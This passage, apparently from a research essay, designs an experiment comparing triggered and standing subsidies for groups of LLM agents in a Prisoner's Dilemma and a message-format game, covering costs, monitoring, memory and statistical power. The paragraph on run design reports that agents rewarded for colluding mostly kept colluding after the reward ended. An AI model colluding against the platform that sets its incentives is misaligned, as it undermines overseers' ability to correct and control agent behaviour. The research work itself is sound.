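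In the main version, all agents should learn only the current reward and the current count. If the trigger were announced, agents could plan around it, and the replay would not match the announcement. A second version could announce the trigger to measure how much anticipation matters. Notices must also be the same under every policy, unlike in the Cournot experiment.

Theory predicts opposite results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the choice between two message formats, so the experiment should use both. Suppose all 20 agents take the better option in each round, and each run lasts 100 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standing reward of 1.2 keeps everyone cooperating and costs 24 units a round. A trigger at ten cooperators makes the agents swing between full cooperation and full defection, which halves both the cooperation and the platform's costs compared with the standing reward.

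In the format game, a subsidy of 1.1 gets all 20 agents to switch to format A in the first round. The triggered subsidy then ends permanently, having cost 22 units, while a standing subsidy costs 2,200 over the whole run.

Giving each policy the same fixed budget could decide the result in advance. With 220 units, a standing subsidy for format A could pay all 20 agents only 0.11 a round for 100 rounds, too little to persuade anyone to switch. A fairer test would try several reward sizes under each policy and compare the lowest total cost of reaching the same target, such as 18 of 20 agents using A throughout the last 50 rounds. Since populations may respond abruptly, some rewards should be just above and some just below the level at which agents are expected to switch. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each policy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for instance, screened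 several versions of their ladder before the main experiment.

The budget should also include the cost of monitoring. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that taxes agents to pay for both bonuses and identifying cooperators. If the government sometimes misidentifies cooperators, the bonus it needs depends on its accuracy and on the current level of cooperation, and full cooperation becomes impossible. In the format game, checking each agent at a cost of 0.2 units a round would add 400 units to the cost of either policy. The triggered subsidy would still be much cheaper, but monitoring would make up 95% of its cost.

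Each run needs a new group of agents, because if the same agents went through two policies, the first could affect the results of the second. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had earned a reward for colluding mostly continued after the reward stopped. Penalties did not reliably end the collusion, but wiping both agents' memories ended it every time. Within a run, though, the agents should keep their memories, because a temporary intervention may depend on them for its lasting effect.

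A short test beforehand should check that the agents respond to incentives at all, since most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested hardly reacted to the level of risk. The platform should impose any fines itself instead of letting agents punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds that punishment between agents lowered contributions in four of the nine models where this comparison was possible.

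Agents in the same run influence one another, so 20 agents in one run count as a single observation. If the standing reward succeeded in 60% of runs and the triggered reward in 80%, researchers would need about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Cournot experiment had about 80 runs for each policy, but seven would be far too few.
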